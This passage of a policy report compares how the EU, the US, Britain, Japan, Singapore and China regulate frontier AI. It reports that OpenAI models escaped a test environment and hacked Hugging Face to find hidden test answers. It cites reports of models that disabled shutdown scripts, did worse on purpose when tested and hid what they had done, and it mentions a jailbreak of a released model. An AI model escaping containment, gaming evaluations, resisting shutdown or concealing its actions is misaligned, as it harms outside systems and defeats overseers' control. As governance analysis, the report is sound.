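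Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in early 2026, also made a political case for streamlining the rules. Marilena Raouna, one of its deputy ministers, called streamlining "essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty", according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. The argument is that European companies will depend less on American and Chinese technology if they can spend less on paperwork and more on building their own. But the high-risk rules also apply to American and Chinese companies selling in Europe, so a delay helps them too.

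Opponents of the delay argued that it would deny people the rules' protection. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that someone refused a loan by a biased AI model might never find out or be able to challenge the decision, Machine Herald reported. A coalition of 127 civil society groups, trade unions and other organisations asked the Commission to drop the Omnibus altogether. Governments had also caused some of the problems behind the delay, since it was their job to set up the national authorities. If governments can get a deadline extended by missing it, those that dislike a rule have less reason to prepare for it.

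The delay affects frontier AI indirectly. If a bank built its loan software on a frontier model, the model developer's duties would apply, but the rules for using the model in lending would not take effect until December 2027.

The Omnibus also gave the Commission more power. The Commission's AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The governments that wanted a delay therefore agreed to more central control over frontier companies, most of which are American. They may have found this easier to accept than burdens on their own industries.

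### Who enforces the rules

A separate regulation, in force since August 10, 2026, governs how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and imposes fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation covers how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

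The AI Office is small for this job. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

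The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget, which national governments negotiate with Parliament. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the budget procedure. National governments can therefore still affect how well the Commission enforces the rules for frontier models, even if they can no longer change those rules.

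Enforcement is also politically risky. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. Touzet, whose organisation was among them, thought the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

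### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, less than two weeks before the new powers began, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web reported that they were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

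The systemic-risk rules are meant for cases much like this one. The Commission lists cyber offence and loss of control among the dangers that developers must address, and both occurred together here. The case also weakens the argument that France, Germany and Italy made in 2023, because the developer was testing these models and nobody had put them to a harmful use.

Even so, it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the Act. Other laws cover breaking into computers. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to show that the company failed in one of its duties, such as properly assessing the risk that a model would escape. OpenAI appears to have done better on reporting. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

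The harder problem is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers thought the exemption covered the testing. If they are right, a company could cause serious damage while testing a model in July and not be subject to the rules for that model until it starts selling it in September.

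The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face's real systems, but OpenAI had intended to keep it inside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape further blurs the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing, which is often blurred already, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*.

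Much may depend on which models were involved. The Next Web identified one as Sol, an OpenAI flagship. If a model is already on sale in the EU, its developer must keep assessing and reducing its risks, and it is hard to describe a new test of that model as pre-release work. Testing an unreleased model would be easier to defend. But a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and it can know this in the middle of training. That requirement would be odd if the systemic-risk rules only began at release.

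There are good reasons to exempt research. Developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and if every accident during a test led to a fine, some might test or report less. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the AI Act often does not account for how academic researchers work. But the July incident happened during testing, so an exemption for all testing would cover incidents like it. A narrower exemption might protect the research and still require the developer to contain the model securely.

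Two facts could also limit any penalty. First, the incident happened before the Commission had the power to fine, although the duties had applied since August 2025. Second, the Act addresses risks to the EU, while Soares describes Hugging Face as an American platform. This may be one reason the Commission has asked where the EU was affected.

In June, before the incident, Virkkunen said the Act didn't need an update for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because its rules already covered them (Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026)). The Hugging Face case will test whether the existing rules do cover agents.

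### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used its new powers in August. Virkkunen said it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

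OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin reported in October. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control on October 9. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

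Some campaigners thought this was too slow and took their case to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, wrote an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for full enforcement, starting with evaluations of the models and extending to fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about, for instance, training compute and test results. They argued that these measures would be good for European companies, nearly the opposite of what France and Germany had assumed in 2023. They also supported a Canadian proposal for a new international body.

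The request for verification seems the strongest part of the letter. The AI Office's safety team of around 40 people can read a company's risk assessment but would struggle to repeat the tests behind it for every leading model.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same people said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would get around the exemption. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

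## How do the United States, Britain and other governments differ from the EU?

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, yet in June 2026 its government made a company withdraw two frontier models within hours, something the European Commission has never done. Three American states have passed frontier AI laws. Britain tests the most capable models, but no law obliges companies to cooperate. Japan and Singapore rely mostly on guidance.

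### From Biden's order to Vance's speech

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), used a Cold War defence-production law to require information from AI companies. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, explain how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not require companies to get a licence or give officials new power to stop a release.

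An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so the next president can cancel it without asking Congress. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, according to the legal news site Mondaq. He then ordered agencies to roll back policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*. The EU can't change its rules this fast. Postponing part of the AI Act required a new law, which Parliament and the member states spent months negotiating.

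Vice President J.D. Vance presented the new policy at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He wanted to talk about AI opportunity, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

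Even so, the US government kept testing frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates them before release if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and other leading companies joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that prefers this arrangement to new legislation.

### The June 2026 order

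In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May, Trump and the people around him had shifted their rhetoric, Shivaram (2026) reported for NPR in *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*. Trump planned to sign an order on powerful models on May 21, dropped the plan at the last minute, and signed one on June 2. An earlier draft had asked companies to share their models with the government for 90 days before release, and the final text cut this to 30, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*.

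*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

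The test is in some ways a better criterion than a compute threshold, because it measures what a model can do. But it covers only cyberattacks, whereas the EU's rules also cover biological weapons. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Since the test is classified, the public can't check where the government has set the threshold.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

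On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

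The department didn't publish its legal reasoning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that it was probably using the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. They had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

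The rules probably don't stretch this far. Fable's users received only its answers over the internet, never its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software remotely. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objected that the letter required a licence for the two models and did not mention individual answers.

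The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that it could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. The company said that Fable had written code to exploit one flaw, and that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders with access to those models could repeat the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court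 at the time, so it is hard to rule out that the government was partly punishing Anthropic.

The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result an uneasy truce. European customers had lost access without warning. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that the shutdown had angered Europeans, hurt people defending against cyberattacks and helped Chinese competitors.

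### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, called the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He had made the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do, because a company that waits for the government's approval in effect needs a licence. The government first set up a voluntary programme. Ten days later it showed what could happen to a company that refused its requests. Two weeks after that, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". In July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

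Conner's employer is close to the Democrats, but the argument also appears on the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says events have proved correct its writer's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the order would work as involuntary licensing.

The word may not fit, because OpenAI was legally free to refuse and the government has used export controls this way against only one company, for less than three weeks. The legal site Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system unless an existing or new statute supported it. That is probably right about a general system, but it is less reassuring for a single company that receives a letter on a Friday and has to comply that evening.

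"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. The arrangement may have given them less protection than ordinary licensing, in which applicants can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, went to court for information about the framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it leaves out open models, so it does little about the best Chinese ones.

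Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters particularly to the EU because the AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it. A company that had promised the US government not to share the model could then face conflicting demands from the US and the EU.

### What Trump and Congress want

Trump spent the summer resisting new AI controls in Congress, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United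 States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

These statements are more consistent than they look. Trump objects to general laws that would bind companies but seems comfortable with officials intervening case by case. The EU takes nearly the opposite approach. Its rules are public and apply to every developer above a threshold, and the Commission must follow a set procedure before it can punish anyone.

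Some members of Congress want a federal AI law. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model before release would go further than the EU's AI Act, which does not require developers to get permission to launch. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). Either draft could therefore shift power over AI from the states to the federal government.

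### California, New York and Illinois

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three frontier laws. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty covers a gap that lawyers see in how the AI Act treats research before release.

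| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | since January 2026 | from January 1, 2027 | from the start of 2027 |
| Main targets | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | large frontier developers |
| Safety framework | must publish | must publish | must publish |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | set by the state law |
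| Notable extra | protection for whistleblowers | registration with the state | yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers reported that New York had already opened registration. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits could be the most useful of these duties, because under the California law the public mostly has to rely on a company's own claim that it follows its framework.

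California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is several hundred times higher.

The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws. An earlier executive order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones by March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and legislators from both parties kept passing AI laws, Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*.

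### Britain, Japan and Singapore

Britain decided to learn about frontier models before writing a law for them. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. The following month his government launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. Britain otherwise relied on existing regulators, such as those for privacy, competition and medicines, to apply general principles to AI in their own fields.

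The Labour government that took office in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. The institute depends on companies to give it access, but it has built up expertise that regulators elsewhere lack, with more than 100 technical staff, compared with about 40 in the AI Office's safety team. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, it reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. If a company ignores such a finding, the institute can't order it to act.

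Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but its main purpose is to promote the technology. The law lets the government investigate misuse and advise companies, which are expected to cooperate, but it contains no fines. Officials can still use older laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Japan has also favoured international guidelines, and during its G7 presidency in 2023 it led the work on the group's code of conduct for AI developers.

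Singapore has no general AI law. It publishes detailed voluntary frameworks for companies, including one for AI agents released in January 2026, and offers tools they can use to test their own systems. It does legislate on narrower problems. At Davos in 2024, Teo said that deepfakes were ready for regulation, and later that year parliament banned realistic fakes of candidates during elections. This approach is sensible for a country with few frontier developers, since a strict Singaporean law would do little to change how companies in California train their models.

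### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a closed model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it worldwide.

This is five times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission and meet both the basic documentation duties and the four extra duties for models with systemic risk. It can contest the presumption, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

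In California, the same model has used half of the 10^26 operations needed to count as a frontier model, so the company does not have to provide a framework or incident reports for it. But California also counts the computing power spent on further training. If the company used another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

Computing power doesn't matter under the federal order. The company can ask the NSA whether the model's hacking ability makes it a covered frontier model, and can then offer early access. Neither is legally required, but after June 2026 a careful company would probably do both. In Britain, the company may refuse a request from the AI Security Institute to test the model, although ordinary laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

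A compute threshold can miss a capable model. Suppose last year's best model took 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and better training methods have since cut the compute needed for the same ability to a fifth. This year's model matches it with 5 × 10^25. California's law covers only the older model, though the two are equally dangerous. Another fivefold improvement would bring the figure down to 10^25, the EU's threshold. Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers or running it for longer on each request, and the small model's training compute doesn't fully reflect either method.

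Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan counted all the training that California's law counts, some frontier models may already fall outside the state's definition. The Commission can designate a capable model below its threshold if someone notices it, but California officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

### Has the Brussels effect reached frontier AI?

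The best evidence that EU rules are spreading concerns companies in general. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to research reported in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). This is a sign of influence, but a company can cite the Act without complying with it, and the figure excludes companies that never mention it.

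OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other frontier developers signed the Code of Practice, but they all sell in Europe, so this mainly shows that they want an easy way to comply there. EU rules have an effect outside Europe because a company usually trains one model for the whole world. If the EU requires extra tests of that model, for biological risks for example, Americans benefit too. It is hard to say how many of the tests are extra, because Anthropic published a policy for handling dangerous abilities in September 2023, before the AI Act became law, and other developers soon followed. The Code and the California law both drew on what leading companies were already doing.

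Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the Code. In 2024 it also withheld from developers based in the EU its models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company that can afford to skip part of the European market doesn't have to adopt European rules anywhere.

Few governments have copied the EU closely. South Korea came closest, with a law in force since January 2026 that puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses of AI and on very large models. But it sets the threshold for those models at 10^26 operations, rather than the EU's 10^25, and its fines are far smaller. Brazil's Senate passed a bill based on levels of risk in 2024. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when its parliament was suspended in January 2025. California's legislators wanted binding rules, but they also used 10^26, which they took from Biden's order.

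The US government is also pressing the EU to weaken its rules. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in Brussels that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. American officials have complained most about the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, but Kratsios has criticised the AI Act by name. So far the pressure has not clearly affected the rules for frontier AI. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus a few days before Lutnick's visit, European governments and companies had their own reasons to want it, and it did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

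The pressure could have more effect on enforcement, where the Commission can decide how strictly to apply the rules without changing a law. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to new tariffs on European exports. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos also showed European officials that Washington can cut off European companies' access to models at a few hours' notice.

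## How does China regulate AI, and how close are its rules to Europe's?

China's binding AI rules are mostly about what AI services tell the public. Before a company can launch a chatbot for general use, it has to show officials that the chatbot handles political and other sensitive questions acceptably. The EU doesn't require permission to launch, but it asks much more of companies that build frontier models.

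China has no counterpart to the AI Act. In November it still had no dedicated national AI law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has instead issued narrower rules one at a time, usually together with other ministries. The CAC also oversees internet censorship, which helps explain the rules' focus.

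### The binding rules

The oldest of these rules took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses the videos, news or products a person sees. A company must register its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". This phrase, which the CAC took from its 2018 rules for blogs, forums and similar services, covers almost anything that could spread opinions or bring people together. The algorithm rules also protect consumers and workers. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use people's habits to charge them unfairly different prices.

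Rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023. Companies must label realistic fakes and verify their users' identities. Those that offer tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. The CAC had finished these rules just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they were not a reaction to it.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and are still the main rules for chatbots. They make companies responsible for the content their services generate. Content must reflect "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the political system or harm national unity. Companies must also use lawfully obtained training data, respect copyright and privacy, and try to prevent discrimination. An earlier draft would have required all output to be true and accurate, a standard no chatbot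 could have met. Under the final version, companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy.

Since September 2025, companies have had to put two labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One is visible or audible to people, and the other, in the file's metadata, identifies the company that generated the content. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users when they find it.

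An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains a general article on AI that promises support for research and closer monitoring of risks. The amendments also raised some fines. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies published a policy document on AI agents. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as a separate subject of regulation. Until then, regulators had concentrated on generative AI, model filings, content moderation and data.

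### Taking a chatbot to market

A company that wants to launch a chatbot for the public in China must first carry out a security assessment. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out how to do this in 2024, and a national standard incorporated the main tests in 2025. Both documents are formally recommendations, but officials use them to judge applications.

The committee lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as content that damages the country's image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The others include stealing trade secrets, infringing people's privacy and giving unreliable answers in fields like medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 and has people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. No more than 100 of those answers may be unacceptable.

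The company then tests which questions its chatbot refuses. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it ought to answer. The second group includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. The company also checks at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and no more than 160 of them may be unacceptable.

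Next, the company files its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords with the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the chatbot before the file goes to Beijing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. A company that builds its product on a model already on file can usually go through a shorter local registration. The Chinese term for the main procedure means "filing", but in practice it works like a licence, because a public chatbot can't lawfully launch until the CAC accepts the file.

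After launch, the company must label the chatbot's output and handle complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, remove it, prevent a repeat by retraining the model or taking other steps, and report it to the authorities.

Under the Interim Measures, officials can warn a company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law also allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (a little over €1 million) for the most serious failures to block illegal content, and the privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. For a start-up with one popular app, a suspension could do more damage than either fine.

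### Models the public never uses

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that gives its staff a chatbot for summarising contracts therefore doesn't have to file it or put it through the content tests, but it must still follow the laws on cybersecurity, personal data and copyright. Teo, the Singaporean minister, described this difference at Davos.

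The exemption makes sense if the main danger is that a chatbot will influence public opinion, because a tool that summarises contracts inside a bank won't do that, but it makes less sense for frontier AI. A model that is very good at hacking could do serious damage from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a Chinese company had run that test on an unreleased model, the Interim Measures would not have covered it, although China's laws against hacking would have. European lawyers see a similar gap in the AI Act, but China's is wider because its exemption covers internal use as well as research.

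The Interim Measures regulate services, so a Chinese developer that runs its own public chatbot has to file it with regulators. It is less clear what the Measures require of a developer that only publishes a model's weights for others to download.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials discuss the dangers of frontier AI in much more detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which isn't law. TC260 first published the framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. It prepared the third version under the CAC's guidance and released it on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026).

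TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It included the risk that AI would help non-experts build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it presented loss of control as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described this version as more like a declaration of goals and principles.

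The second version responded to the spread of open-weight models and to models that reason at length before answering. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, said the risks it covered had evolved significantly, but that the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content remained. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

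TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as having already started. The committee cites reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. The framework doesn't name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but this description closely fits the incident involving them. In the preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself faster and faster, and that people should watch whether this will exceed their ability to foresee and control it.

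The committee also warns that attackers can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving a model instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent might start an attack on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. Other dangers include agents with more access than they need, attackers who tamper with the tools an agent relies on, and false information planted in an agent's memory. The Framework has a separate appendix on managing these risks.

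The committee notes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because a single company designs their safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair, but the second is also convenient for China, whose leading developers publish more of their models than American developers do.

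The same document makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It is therefore partly a statement of industrial and foreign policy.

None of the three versions is binding in itself. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026) that the Framework is not a compulsory law but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. The recommended tests for chatbots show how this can work, because companies follow them to get through the CAC's filing process. No such process covers dangerous abilities such as hacking, so a company that ignored the passages on loss of control would have less to fear.

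Testing is also incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said in CCTV News' *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) that China still needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another expert described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. European campaigners have asked for much the same system.

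### The promised AI law

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a "foundational and comprehensive" AI law. Wang Ruomeng, an agency official, also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems, Caixin reported. A standard that covered the whole life cycle would include training and internal testing, which the Interim Measures barely cover.

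The news aggregator AiSeek reported in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) that some coverage presented the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to stop AI from escaping human control, and that the reports gave no timetable. Wang's remarks, as Caixin quoted them, don't mention loss of control, so that description seems to go well beyond the announcement.

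A law may not come soon. The Chinese cabinet listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise to work on AI legislation. In early 2026 the justice minister said that research on such a law would speed up that year. The November announcement is stronger because it calls for one general law as well as rules for particular uses, but the government has not published a draft.

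### The Qiushi essay

Two weeks after the announcement, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, printed a much starker warning. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on November 27 in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

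In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

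The warning is a single sentence in a long essay that is mostly about inequality between countries and the weaknesses of international institutions. Qing's proposals are modest, recommending that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, to build trust. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it is a slow way to address a threat to human survival.

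The warning wasn't the only one, however. In July, Zhong Yan (2026) had used the Hugging Face incident in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, published on the same website, to argue that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also thought that the EU's strict rules hindered innovation and that the United States paid too little attention to safety. The same month, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain "under human control", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. TC260 and Qing both repeat that part of Xi's speech almost word for word. Keeping humans in control is therefore official policy, but the three texts are not independent judgements of how likely humans are to lose control.

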